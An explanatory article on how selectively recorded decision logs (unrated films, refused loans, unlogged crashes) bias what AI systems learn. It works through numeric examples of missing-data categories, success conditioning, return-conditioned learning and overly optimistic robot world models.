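# Selection effects in logged decision data and the values learned from them

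## What is logged decision data, and how do episodes go missing from it?

Logged decision data are records of past decisions by people or systems, and of what followed. Examples include a film site's history of recommendations and star ratings, a hospital's treatment records, a lender's loan files and a robot's stored practice runs. Developers train AI systems on such records because trying out new decisions on patients, borrowers or customers can be slow, costly or dangerous. The records are seldom complete. Some episodes never reach the training set, often because of how they turned out, and a system trained on the rest can be wrong about which actions lead to good outcomes or about what people want.

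*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a film site trying to find out whether its users prefer comedies or horror films. Users tend to rate the films they enjoyed and leave the others unrated. In the extreme case, every rating is five stars for both genres, and an analyst would conclude that users like the two equally. The site might then recommend comedies and horror films at random to everybody, including people who hate horror.

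### The parts of a record

An episode is one complete run of decisions and its outcome. At each step the decision-maker faces a state, which is the part of the situation that matters for the decision, and takes an action. On the film site, the state might be a viewer's history and the time of day, the action is the film the site recommends, and the outcome is how much the viewer enjoyed it. That episode has one step, while a stay in intensive care has many, with a new state and choice of treatment every few hours.

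For longer episodes researchers attach a number, the reward, to each step and add the rewards up. The sum is the return. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The standard formal model of such problems, which Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set out, is the Markov decision process. In it the next state depends on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier.

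The behaviour policy is the rule, person or system whose decisions produced the log. Its action propensity is the probability with which it chose the logged action in the logged state. A learner usually wants to evaluate a different policy that nobody has tried yet. Estimating how well that policy would do from the behaviour policy's log is called off-policy evaluation.

The word "values" has two senses here. A value estimate is a learner's estimate of the expected outcome of an action or policy, such as the average number of stars viewers would give if the site recommended more horror. Learned preferences are a system's inferences about what people want, such as that a particular viewer likes comedies. Systems often learn both from the same ratings, but either can go wrong without the other. For example, a hospital log may produce a bad value estimate for a drug even when the system isn't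 inferring anyone's preferences.

### Five points of loss

Some gaps arise because nobody took the action. A recommender that filters out films with low predicted ratings collects no evidence on whether the viewer would have liked them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems* that some users have zero probability of seeing some items. When the action propensity is zero, no episode takes place, so strictly speaking none has gone missing, and even a carefully kept log contains no evidence of how the user would have responded.

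A decision can also prevent its outcome from being observed. A lender who refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, and an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hired. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses both examples. "Selective labels" is the usual term for outcomes that are observed under only one of the two decisions. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model scores each applicant and accepts those above a threshold, so the current model determines which outcomes are available for training the next one.

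Other records begin normally but end early. In a sepsis dataset that Wang and colleagues discuss, patients who died have shorter records and tended to have higher organ failure scores. The later hours of the log therefore mostly describe patients who were less ill. Early discharge also cuts records short for a reason related to health. A follow-up appointment missed for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition distorts the data much less.

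Very often a person decides whether an episode enters the log. A viewer may close the film site without leaving a rating, and someone who got a useless answer from a chatbot may not bother to share the conversation. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, point out that two such choices combine on a film site, where people tend to watch what they expect to like and then to rate what they have watched.

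Finally, the people who assemble the training set may discard records. In the same researchers' study of online radio users, 35,786 people contributed data, but most of the analysis uses only the 5,400 survey participants who already had at least ten ratings in the service's database. The prediction experiments needed this filter, but it removes people who seldom rate anything. Automatic filters can select on the outcome by design, as when a language model's training system keeps only the attempts at a mathematics problem that ended in the right answer.

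Selective recording is any process that makes some episodes more likely than others to reach the training set. An episode's recording propensity is the probability that it reaches the training set, given that it happened. When an episode must pass several stages to be recorded, its propensity is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage after the ones before it, so modest differences multiply. Suppose viewers who like a film finish it 90 percent of the time and then rate it 40 percent of the time, while viewers who dislike it finish it 50 percent of the time and then rate it 10 percent of the time. The recording propensities are 36 percent and 5 percent, so a viewing is about seven times as likely to be recorded if the viewer liked the film.

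How much of the episode is missing also matters. The lender still has the refused application on file, but does not know whether the applicant would have repaid. A site that collects volunteered conversations has no data from people who did not volunteer, and may not know how many there were.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of it being missing depends on. The scheme goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) and now has three categories. Seaman, Galati and colleagues note in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) that Rubin's paper defined "missing at random" but did not use the phrase "missing completely at random", which later writers often credit to it.

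Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, illustrate the categories with a school survey in which age and gender come from school records but some pupils do not report their weight. In the table, X is everything the log always contains, Y is the outcome that may be missing, and R = 1 means that the outcome was logged.

| Category | Condition | School survey | Film site |
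|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | P(R=1 given X, Y) is the same for all | Pupils lose questionnaires by accident | A server fault wipes out a random batch of ratings |
| Missing at random | P(R=1 given X, Y) depends on X only | Older teenagers refuse to answer, and age is on file | Phone users rate less often, and the log shows the device |
| Missing not at random | P(R=1 given X, Y) still depends on Y after allowing for X | Obese pupils are embarrassed to give their weight | Viewers skip the rating when they disliked the film |

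The term "missing at random" misleads many readers, because such data may be missing in a very systematic way. The observed variables only have to account for the pattern. The category therefore depends on what the log contains as well as on how people behave. If the film site did not record which device each person used, and phone users also enjoyed films less, the same data would be missing not at random.

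The log alone can't show which category applies. For example, a log of 120 episodes that look alike in everything observed might contain 40 successes, 20 failures and 60 blanks. Perhaps there were 80 successes and 40 failures, and half of each were recorded. In that case the outcome had no influence on recording, and the complete-case estimate, which uses only the recorded episodes, gives the correct success rate of 67 percent. But perhaps there were 60 successes and 60 failures, and two thirds of the successes were recorded but only one third of the failures. The true rate is then 50 percent. Both possibilities produce the same log, and collecting more episodes in the same way would not help to choose between them.

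Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved this in general in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. They start with any fitted model in which the gaps depend on unseen outcomes. Such a model includes a distribution of the missing outcomes given the observed data and the pattern of gaps. This distribution comes from the modeller's assumptions alone. Replacing it with the one that missingness at random would imply gives a second model that fits everything observed exactly as well. The two models differ only in their predictions for the missing outcomes.

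As a partial exception, Mohan and Pearl show that a version of the condition stated for whole variables, slightly stronger than Rubin's, has testable consequences when at least two variables have gaps. Suppose that both the rating and the viewing time are sometimes missing from the film log. If, among viewers who left a rating, those who gave low ratings are more likely to lack a viewing time, even after allowing for everything fully observed, then the data are not missing at random in this sense. But no test can verify that the condition holds, and when the outcome is the only incomplete variable, as in a loan file, the condition cannot be tested at all. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice has to rest on knowledge of the setting, such as why patients leave a hospital or why viewers leave ratings.

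### Confounding and distribution shift

Even a complete log can mislead if there is confounding, which occurs when a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) gives the example of people who carry matches. They have more lung cancer than other people because smoking leads to both, but the matches themselves are harmless. In a hospital log, the hidden cause might be frailty that a doctor notices but doesn't record. If frail patients get the stronger drug, the drug looks worse than it is.

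Choosing actions at random removes confounding, since nothing about the patient can then influence the treatment. Wu and colleagues stress that it does not remove selective recording, because episodes can still drop out after the choice. For example, a company that runs a perfectly randomised experiment but analyses only the users who filled in the questionnaire is still working with selectively recorded data.

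Distribution shift here means a mismatch between the log and what it is used for. A new policy may lead to situations that the old one rarely or never reached. For example, a robot whose log covers only dry floors has no record of the wet ones it will meet on a new route through the kitchen. This gap exists even though nobody removed any episodes and there is no hidden cause. Actions with zero propensity are examples of both this problem and the first point of loss. Wu and colleagues count items that users never see as a form of selection bias, because the sample then differs from the population of interest.

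### Selection on a common effect

Hernán and colleagues use "selection bias" more narrowly, for the bias that arises when an analysis includes only cases that share some effect of two different causes. The classic example, from Berkson's *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946), concerns diabetes and gallbladder disease among hospital patients.

In an invented population of 10,000 people, one in ten has diabetes and one in ten has gallbladder disease. The two diseases are unrelated, so 100 people have both. Everyone with either disease goes into hospital, as do 900 of the 8,100 people with neither. Among the 1,000 diabetic inpatients, 100 have gallbladder disease, or 10 percent, the same rate as in the population. Among the 1,800 other inpatients, 900 have it, or 50 percent. The rate is higher in this second group because a patient without diabetes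 must be in hospital for some other reason, and gallbladder disease is a common one. Someone who studied only the hospital's records might wrongly conclude that diabetes protects against gallbladder disease.

The false link can also be positive, if having both diseases raises the chance of admission by more than their separate effects multiplied together. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* reports a real case from a 1979 paper by David Sackett, who interviewed random samples of the general population about respiratory disease and disease of the locomotor system. In the whole sample, the two were practically unrelated, with relative odds of 1.06 (1 means no link). Among people hospitalized in the previous six months, the relative odds were 4.06.

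In decision data the two causes are typically the action and the outcome. Imagine technicians who try an ordinary repair method 100 times and an unusual one 100 times, and succeed half the time with each. They file a report only if the method was unusual or the repair worked. The file then holds 50 ordinary repairs, all successful, and 100 unusual ones, of which 50 failed. A learner that estimates success rates from the file alone will get 100 percent for the ordinary method and 50 percent for the unusual one, and will avoid the unusual method even though both work equally well.

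## What does a learner get from imitating successful episodes when none are missing?

Developers often train a policy to imitate only the episodes that ended well, a practice called success conditioning. In the simplest case, they start from a complete log and discard the failures, so the log still contains every success, whichever actions led to it. This case is the baseline for judging what selective recording changes.

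Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts to pick up a mug. It grips the handle 20 times and succeeds 16 times, and grips the rim 80 times and succeeds 32 times. A third of the 48 successes used the handle, so a policy that imitates the successes will grip the handle a third of the time, up from a fifth. Its success rate will rise from 48 percent to about 53 percent, compared with the 80 percent it would get by always gripping the handle.

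### The formula and its uses

Bayes' rule gives the new policy in general:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here π₀(a | s) is the behaviour policy's probability of taking action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the success rate after that action in that state, and V(s) is the overall success rate from that state. For the handle, the probability is 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.48, or 0.33. An action that the behaviour policy never took keeps a probability of zero, however good it might be.

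The learner only has to predict which action comes next in the successful episodes to get the right proportions, without estimating Q or V. This simplicity is much of the method's appeal. In 2007, Peters and Schaal proposed reward-weighted regression for robot control, which already weighted actions by the rewards that followed. In 2019, Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, in which a network takes the desired return as an input and outputs an action. In 2021, Chen and colleagues introduced Decision Transformers, which do this with the type of network used in large language models, trained on logged episodes. The user then asks for a high return. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the formula still holds in this case, with the probability of the requested return replacing the success rate.

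Goal-conditioned learning labels each episode by the situation it reached instead of by its return. A robot that tried to push a block left but pushed it right has still given a good example of pushing right. Emmons and colleagues' *RvS* (2021) put the goal and return versions into one framework. With language models, imitating successful episodes usually means rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning, in which the model writes many answers, a checker rejects the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest.

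Failures can still be useful for other purposes. In *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026), a model that predicts both images and actions learns from failed attempts what failure looks like, but learns which actions to take only from successful ones.

### A cautious improvement

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that imitating successful episodes, or success conditioning, is the exact solution to a trust-region problem. Until then it was unclear what problem, if any, it solved. A trust-region problem asks for the policy with the largest estimated improvement among those close to the old policy. The search is restricted to nearby policies because the estimate comes from the old policy's episodes and becomes unreliable further away.

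In success conditioning the measure of closeness is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = Σ (π₊(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a)

The sum runs over the actions available in a state, and the problem averages it over states, weighted by how often successful episodes visit them. Because of the division by π₀(a), moving probability towards an action that the behaviour policy rarely took increases the sum greatly. Russo compares this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure. Under a fixed limit, an action with a small probability δ can rise to roughly √δ with chi-squared and to roughly 1/log(1/δ) with Kullback–Leibler. For a one-in-a-million action, these are about 0.1 percent and 7 percent, up to constants that depend on the limit.

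In most trust-region methods the developer chooses how far the policy may move. Here the log determines it, through a quantity that Russo calls action influence:

I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / V(s))²

The standard deviation weights each action by how often the behaviour policy chooses it. Action influence is large when the choice of action greatly affects success, and zero when the behaviour policy always takes the same action.

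Russo's main result is that three quantities are exactly equal in every state: the action influence, the chi-squared distance between the old and new policies, and the relative gain in success from making one choice with the new policy and then continuing with the old one. In the mug example all three are 0.11, which matches the rise from 48 to 53 percent. A developer can therefore check the new policy before deployment by comparing it with the old one on states from the successful episodes, which gives an estimate of the improvement without new trials or labels.

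Since action influence can't be negative, using the new policy for one choice never lowers the chance of success from any state. Russo shows that the same is true of using it for every choice, so exact success conditioning gives a policy at least as good as the old one. "Exact" means that the learner reproduces the proportions in the formula perfectly, which a real network with limited data will not quite do.

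Although imitation is safe in this sense, it may improve the policy very little. Russo's example has two slot-machine arms, which succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. The behaviour policy pulls each arm half the time and succeeds half the time. Among the successes, the arms appear in the proportions 0.495 and 0.505, so the new policy pulls them at those rates, and its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. That closes 1 percent of the gap to the best policy, which always pulls the second arm. With enough data, a learner that compared the two success rates would have found the best policy at once.

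Developers can repeat the procedure, collecting new episodes with each improved policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that exact repetition converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy took. Štrupl and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2022 for reward-weighted regression, under somewhat different assumptions. In the mug example, the odds of gripping the handle double each round, and the robot uses the handle 80 percent of the time after four rounds. With Russo's two arms, the odds grow by only 2 percent a round, so the policy would need about 230 rounds to choose the better arm 99 percent of the time.

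For one-step problems, Brun and Sun show that the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best result grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε). For longer episodes with discounted rewards, their upper bound grows as 1/εᵖ, where p depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. These are worst-case bounds, and typical problems may need fewer rounds. Standard methods that compute values explicitly need only about log(1/ε) rounds in the discounted case.

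### Luck

An episode can end well because of good decisions or good luck, and a policy can repeat only the decisions. This makes no difference in some settings, such as when a language model writes an answer. Each new token is added to the text, so the same choices always produce the same answer. But a robot may succeed because the floor happened to be dry, and a card player may win because of a good hand.

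*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a small gambling game. A player has three actions, and the behaviour policy chooses each a third of the time. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average. The milder gamble averages −2.5. It pays 1 in half of plays, so it must lose 6 on average in the other half.

Suppose the log holds 300 episodes and the learner imitates those with a reward of exactly 1. These 150 episodes are all 100 safe choices and 50 of the mild gambles, so the new policy will gamble a third of the time. Its average reward is (1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1), or −0.17, although the safe action always gives 1. A larger log would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. The training examples leave out the losing gambles, so they make the gamble look as dependable as the safe action.

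This result is consistent with Russo's guarantee, which applies to how often a policy succeeds, not to its average reward. Success here means a reward of exactly 1, which the random policy gets 50 percent of the time and the new policy gets 83 percent of the time. A loss of 6 counts the same as any other failure, so the size of the loss has no effect on what the learner imitates.

Imitating successful episodes can lower the average return below the behaviour policy's if the test for success is bad enough. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a certain return of 10 and a 1 percent chance of 100. A learner that imitates the episodes with the highest return will always take the gamble, which returns 1 on average. A behaviour policy that chose each option half the time would average 5.5.

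### Success tests that match the objective, and tests that don't

Russo gives a way to turn returns into successes and failures without changing the objective. The developer rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. Any policy's success rate then equals its average rescaled return, so the guarantee applies to both. In Yang and colleagues' example, the sure 10 is labeled a success 10 percent of the time, and the gamble only when it pays off, which is 1 percent of the time. If the log contains both options equally often, the new policy will take the sure option in 10 cases out of 11, and its average return will rise from 5.5 to about 9.2.

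In practice developers more often use return thresholding, which counts an episode as a success if its return exceeds some fixed level. Keeping the top few percent of episodes is nearly the same thing. A threshold can work better than the faithful labels, because it may separate good actions from mediocre ones more sharply. Russo's formula for the trade-off in a given state is:

gain with the threshold / gain with faithful labels = √(Ĩ / I) × correlation

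where Ĩ is the action influence measured with the threshold test and I is the influence measured with the faithful one. The correlation is between how good each action looks under the two tests. When it is negative, the actions that the threshold favours tend to be the worse ones, and the policy moves in the wrong direction.

An example with 100 arms shows both effects. Ninety-nine are volatile, with rewards that average 0.5 but tend to fall near 0 or 1. The last arm is reliable and averages 0.9. The behaviour policy pulls all of them equally often. Imitating successes under faithful labels raises the good arm's share only from 1 percent to 1.8 percent. With a threshold of 0.8, the good arm passes about 92 percent of the time and a typical volatile arm about 30 percent, so the good arm's share rises to about 3 percent. But raising the threshold to 0.99 means the good arm passes only 1.5 percent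 of the time and a typical volatile arm 6 percent. Imitating those successes makes the good arm rarer than it was in the log, and average performance falls.

Goal-conditioned learning has a different problem, which can arise without any luck. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) considers a log that mixes attempts at several goals. Suppose a robot is already good at reaching both the kitchen and the garage. The learner pools the robot's hallway actions, whichever room it was heading for, and then gives more weight to those that led to the kitchen. The resulting policy is better at reaching the kitchen than the pooled policy, but it can be worse than the robot's original kitchen policy. In the paper's two-task example, returns fall by about 13 percent.

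One proposed correction compares the learned policy with the pooled one and applies the ratio to the original policy for each goal. On an existing set of benchmark tasks, the median improvement was only 3 percent. It was 149 percent when the tasks were altered so that some actions were much more common than others, and 62 percent when some goals were. The problem may not have shown up in the original benchmarks because their data were close to uniform. A developer who cares about only one goal can avoid the problem by collecting every new episode in pursuit of that goal.

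### When imitation finds the best policy

Before Russo's work, researchers mostly asked whether conditioning on a high return recovers the best possible policy. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, showed that it does under fairly strict conditions. The log must contain episodes with the requested return from every starting state. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that an action in a given state almost always has the same result. The request must also stay consistent during the episode, so someone who asked for 10 points and has received 4 must now ask for 6. Finally, the user must know the best achievable return and request it.

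When rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, they prove that the average return falls short of the request by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the probability that a step departs from its usual result, α is the share of logged episodes with the requested return, and H is the number of steps. In a fully deterministic environment ε is zero and the shortfall disappears. But the bound weakens quickly. If one step in 1,000 goes differently, 1 percent of episodes have the requested return and each episode has 10 steps, the bound is 10.2. The largest possible return is 10, so the theorem then promises nothing.

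In one of their examples, how often the behaviour policy chose each arm still affects the new policy, even though the success test is the right one. A good arm succeeds 90 percent of the time but makes up only 10 percent of the log, and a bad arm succeeds 10 percent of the time and makes up the other 90 percent. Both arms supply the same number of successes, so the new policy pulls them equally often and succeeds half the time. This is far better than the behaviour policy's 18 percent, as expected from Russo's guarantee, but far below the 90 percent it would get by always pulling the good arm.

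Long episodes cause trouble even without randomness. If an excellent result requires 20 correct choices in a row, and the behaviour policy gets each right half the time, only about one episode in a million will achieve it. Methods based on dynamic programming, which estimate the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it, don't need the whole sequence to appear in one episode, and they can join parts of different episodes. Suppose one logged journey goes from A to B and then takes a wrong turn, while another starts at B and reaches the destination. Dynamic programming can combine them into a good route from A to the destination. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data.

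The experiments agree with the theory. In one, a point moves around a plane towards a goal surrounded by a ring of penalties, and the log comes from a random walk that rarely scores well. The return-conditioned learners never achieved a positive return there, but they did well when the reward increased gradually towards the goal. On standard maze tasks, the two dynamic programming methods clearly did better. With only 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen, however, return conditioning beat one of them, which was unstable on so little data.

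### Separating luck from choice

Paster and colleagues correct for luck by replacing each episode's own return with the average return of similar episodes. Their method, ESPER, trains a neural network to sort episodes into clusters that reflect which actions the agent chose but not how the environment happened to respond. In the gambling game, winning and losing plays of the same gamble end up in the same cluster and all receive the label −2.5. A policy that aims for a return of 1 then imitates only the safe action.

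ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0 in that game, while a Decision Transformer scored −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81 percent of the time and the Decision Transformer 57 percent. Conservative Q-learning, a strong method that estimates values, won 70 percent. Training on all 5 million frames of the log instead of 5 percent of them did not improve the return-conditioned learner.

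Yang and colleagues found a counterexample to the theory in an early draft of that paper. Paster and colleagues corrected the theory, and their guarantee now requires the policy and the clusters to take account of the whole history of an episode. Yang and colleagues also object that two very different ways of acting can have the same average return, and a learner given only the average will then mix them.

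Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions on a learned summary of the rest of the episode. The summary may contain information about the agent's later actions, but it must not help predict any reward or next state beyond what the history and the current action already reveal. When the policy is in use, the system generates many possible summaries, estimates the average return for each, and acts on the one with the highest estimate. The researchers tested the method on the problem in which a rarely chosen arm is the good one, with 1,000 logged pulls. Return conditioning and imitation of the successful pulls favored neither arm, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result. The method does not solve the problem of joining parts of different episodes.

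Yang and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way achieves the average return predicted for it if the learner fits the data perfectly and if rewards and next states occur as often in the log as in the real environment. A log that is missing some failures may not meet the second condition.

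## How does selective recording change what is learned?

The effect of missing episodes depends on which ones are missing and on what the learner does with the rest. If failures are missing from a log, a learner that estimates success rates may prefer the wrong action, while a learner that imitates successes can end up with the same policy it would have learned from the complete log. Missing successes can mislead both kinds of learner.

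### The odds formula

The simplest case is an action that either succeeds or fails. Its odds of success are the number of successes for each failure, so a success rate of 60 percent means odds of 1.5. Selective recording shrinks the number of successes by one factor and the number of failures by another, and dividing the two gives:

observed odds = true odds × (recording propensity of successes / recording propensity of failures)

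Selective recording affects bias only through the ratio of the propensities to record successes and failures. Losing nine tenths of the episodes at random makes estimates noisier but does not bias them, while losing far fewer can bias them badly if nearly all the lost episodes are failures.

The film site's propensities of 36 and 5 percent give a ratio of 7.2. If one viewer in five likes a film, the true odds are 0.25 and the observed odds are 1.8, so 64 percent of recorded viewers liked it. Popular films also become hard to tell apart, because films that 50 percent and 90 percent of viewers like will score 88 and 98 percent in the log.

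The bias can also change which action looks best. Suppose a behaviour policy tries actions A and B 1,000 times each, and A succeeds 60 percent of the time and B 50 percent. The log contains all the successes and all of A's failures, but only a quarter of B's failures, perhaps because a failed B often crashes the computer that keeps the log. A's estimated success rate is still 60 percent, but B's is now 80 percent (500 of 625 recorded attempts). A learner that picks the action with the higher estimate will always choose B and succeed 50 percent of the time, which is worse than the behaviour policy's 55 percent. In this example, B appears better than A whenever the log contains fewer than two thirds of B's failures.

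If the log also lost three quarters of A's failures, the estimates would be 86 percent for A and 80 percent for B. Both are far too high, but they are in the right order because the formula multiplies both odds by 4. A learner that only had to choose between A and B would choose correctly. It could still choose wrongly between A and a method outside the log, such as one known to succeed 75 percent of the time.

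### Imitating the recorded successes

Success conditioning uses only the successes, so losing the failures does not affect it. In the example with A and B, the log still contains 600 successes with A and 500 with B. The new policy picks A 55 percent of the time, as it would with a complete log, and its success rate rises from 55 to 55.5 percent.

Losing successes is a different matter. Imagine that a supervisor saves only the quick successes, and that A is the slower method. If 30 percent of A's successes and 90 percent of B's reach the log, it will contain 180 successes with A and 450 with B. The learner then picks B five times in seven and succeeds 52.9 percent of the time, below the original 55 percent. In general, the learned policy is

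π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) × k₊(s, a)

where k₊(s, a) is the recording propensity of successes that follow action a in state s. If k₊ is the same for every action in a state, it cancels and the policy is the usual one. The guarantee that success conditioning does no harm therefore depends on recording successes evenly across actions. Some unevenness is tolerable. With these two actions, the policy gets worse than the original only if B's successes are more than 1.2 times as likely as A's to reach the log, because A succeeds 1.2 times as often.

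Russo's formula for mismatched success tests covers this case if we define the test as "succeeded and reached the log". Under that test, A scores 18 percent and B 45 percent, so the scores' correlation with the true success rates is −1. The action influence is also much larger than under the true test, and the policy moves about 4.7 times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. The share of attempts that end as recorded successes still rises from 31.5 to 37.3 percent, so a developer who counted only those would see an improvement.

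### Which learners go wrong, and when

The table compares three learners under several patterns of recording the same 2,000 attempts. One estimates success rates, one imitates every recorded episode, and one imitates only the recorded successes.

| Recording depends on | Example | Estimated success, A and B | A's share, imitating all episodes | A's share, imitating successes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
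| Nothing | Complete log | 60%, 50% | 50% | 55% | Nothing |
| State only | Half of the night shift's attempts are missing | 60%, 50% | 50% | 55% | Nothing within each state |
| State and action | Three quarters of A's attempts are missing | 60%, 50% | 20% | 23% | Both kinds of imitation |
| Outcome | Three quarters of all failures are missing | 86%, 80% | 53% | 55% | Estimates too high, but in the right order |
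| Action and outcome | Three quarters of B's failures are missing | 60%, 80% | 62% | 55% | Estimates in the wrong order; imitation of all episodes distorted |
| Action and outcome | 70% of A's successes and 10% of B's are missing | 31%, 47% | 38% | 29% | All three |

When recording depends only on the state, the learner has less data about some states but the right proportions within each. But an average across all states can still be wrong. For example, if the night shift's work is harder and half of it is missing, the success rate for the whole log will be too high, even though the separate rates for day and night are correct.

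When the chance of recording a decision depends only on the action taken, imitation suffers because the learner copies how often each action appears in the log. Value estimates stay accurate because the log loses the same share of each action's successes and failures. Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for long episodes that may break off early. Complete-case value estimates approach the truth as the log grows if the chance of breaking off depends only on the observed state, action and history, but they can stay biased if it depends on the unseen reward or next state.

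When recording depends only on the outcome, imitating all the recorded episodes can help. A log missing some failures is between the full log and one containing only successes, so the learner shifts slightly towards the better action. If the log is missing successes instead, the learner shifts towards the worse action.

Value estimates are most at risk when recording is a common effect of the action and the outcome. The technicians' file of repairs was such a log, but they reported every success, so a learner that imitated the successes would correctly use the two methods equally often. In a milder version, one filter depends on the action and a separate filter depends on the outcome. The two propensities then multiply, so the ratio in the odds formula is the same for every action and the value estimates keep their order. Both kinds of imitation still go wrong, because the filter on actions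 changes the actions' shares.

### Episodes with many steps

Dropping an episode removes all of its steps, including those from long before anything went wrong. Suppose a delivery robot finds the floor wet on one trip in five. It crashes on half of the wet trips and never on dry ones. The log leaves out every trip that ends in a crash, so out of 100 trips it contains 80 dry ones and 10 wet ones. In the log, driving on wet floors looks as safe as driving on dry ones. Wet floors also appear on 11 percent of logged trips instead of 20, even though no trip was left out because the floor was wet.

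If the chance of recording depends only on what happens from the next state s′ onwards, Bayes' rule gives:

observed P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × k(s′) / k(s, a)

Here k(s′) is the chance that an episode that reaches s′ is logged, and k(s, a) is the average of k(s′) over the possible next states. Episodes with lucky transitions are more likely to be logged, so those transitions are too common in the log. A learner that fits the log perfectly will therefore overestimate how favorable the environment is.

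Suppose the robot can also choose between a shortcut and a long way round. A delivery by the shortcut earns 9 points, a delivery by the long way earns 7, and a crash loses 20. The shortcut crashes one time in ten, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.1 points per trip on average. If the log records every delivery but no crashes, the shortcut appears to be worth 9. The learner will then choose it and lose an average of 0.9 points per trip compared with the long way. It would rank the two routes correctly only if more than two thirds of the crashes were logged.

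Dynamic programming methods then pass this error on to earlier decisions, because they bootstrap, or build each estimate on their own estimates for later states. In Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, the target for each estimate is

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the step and the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the maximum tends to select an action whose value is overestimated, and bootstrapping then spreads the error backwards. The book is concerned with actions that never appear in the log, but an action that appears often, without its crashes, has the same effect. Suppose the robot can accept a job that leads to the start of the shortcut, or another job that reliably pays 8 points. The learner will value the first job at 9, accept it, and earn 6.1 on average. The log was accurate about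 where the job led, and the error came entirely from the later step.

The errors can also build up. A route with ten such shortcuts would get the robot through only 35 percent of the time, but every recorded trip along it would be a success. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes worst cases in which errors in bootstrapped targets grow exponentially with the number of steps. More data reduces random noise in the targets, but it does not remove bias caused by selective recording or by a model's inability to represent the targets.

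Two standard remedies that Che discusses would do little here. One is to rely less on bootstrapping and more on the actual rewards over several steps. But those rewards come from the same surviving trips, so they also average 9 for the shortcut. The other is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from the value of actions with few examples in the log. The penalty is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples, so it will be small for a shortcut with 900 recorded crossings.

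Success conditioning chooses better in this example. If the behaviour policy took each route 100 times, 90 of the 190 successful deliveries used the shortcut, so the new policy takes it slightly less often than before, whether or not the crashes reach the log. But its training episodes are luckier than the situations it will meet. Russo gives a bound on how much this can matter. If a trained network predicts the actions in successful episodes slightly less well than the ideal policy would, its success rate differs from the ideal policy's by at most

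√(M × Δ / 2)

where Δ is the excess prediction loss, and M is the largest ratio between how often successful episodes visit a state and how often the ideal policy will visit it. In a deterministic environment M is 1, and a Δ of 0.02 limits the difference to 10 percentage points. If a lucky break that happens in 1 percent of episodes accounts for half of the successes, M is about 50 and the limit rises to 71 points.

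Determinism helps value estimates too. Wang and colleagues point out that when the state and action fully determine what happens next, recording that depends on the outcome amounts to recording that depends on the state and action. The estimates are then correct for any action in the log. But if the log omits crashes, an action that always causes one would never appear, and the learner would have to guess its value from other actions.

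### Robot models that predict too much success

Recent work has found this kind of optimism in robot world models, which are networks that predict the results of a robot's actions, often as video, so that developers can test policies without a physical robot. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for such models, a real attempt to lift a milk carton failed, but the model generated a successful lift. *MiraBench* attributes the error to training data in which most attempts succeeded.

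In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model predicts success for actions that fail. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by releasing an object too early, and carried them out to see which failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a model trained further on the official data gave 80 percent of 484 failing sequences a value above 0.5, as though they would probably succeed. Adding other altered attempts, both failed and successful, to the training data reduced this share to between 30 and 43 percent in four training runs. On a physical robot arm, the share of failures for which the model predicted something closer to success fell from 90 to 33 percent.

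A fall in optimism does not by itself show that a model has improved, because a model that gives everything a low value is never optimistic. On another set of tasks, the models rated only 2.5 percent of failing sequences above 0.5, but they also rated 99 percent of successful ones below 0.5. The first set showed a real improvement. In the run with the largest drop in optimism, the chance that a successful sequence got a higher value than a failing one rose from 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 74 percent. False alarms on successful sequences also rose, from 31 to 38 percent.

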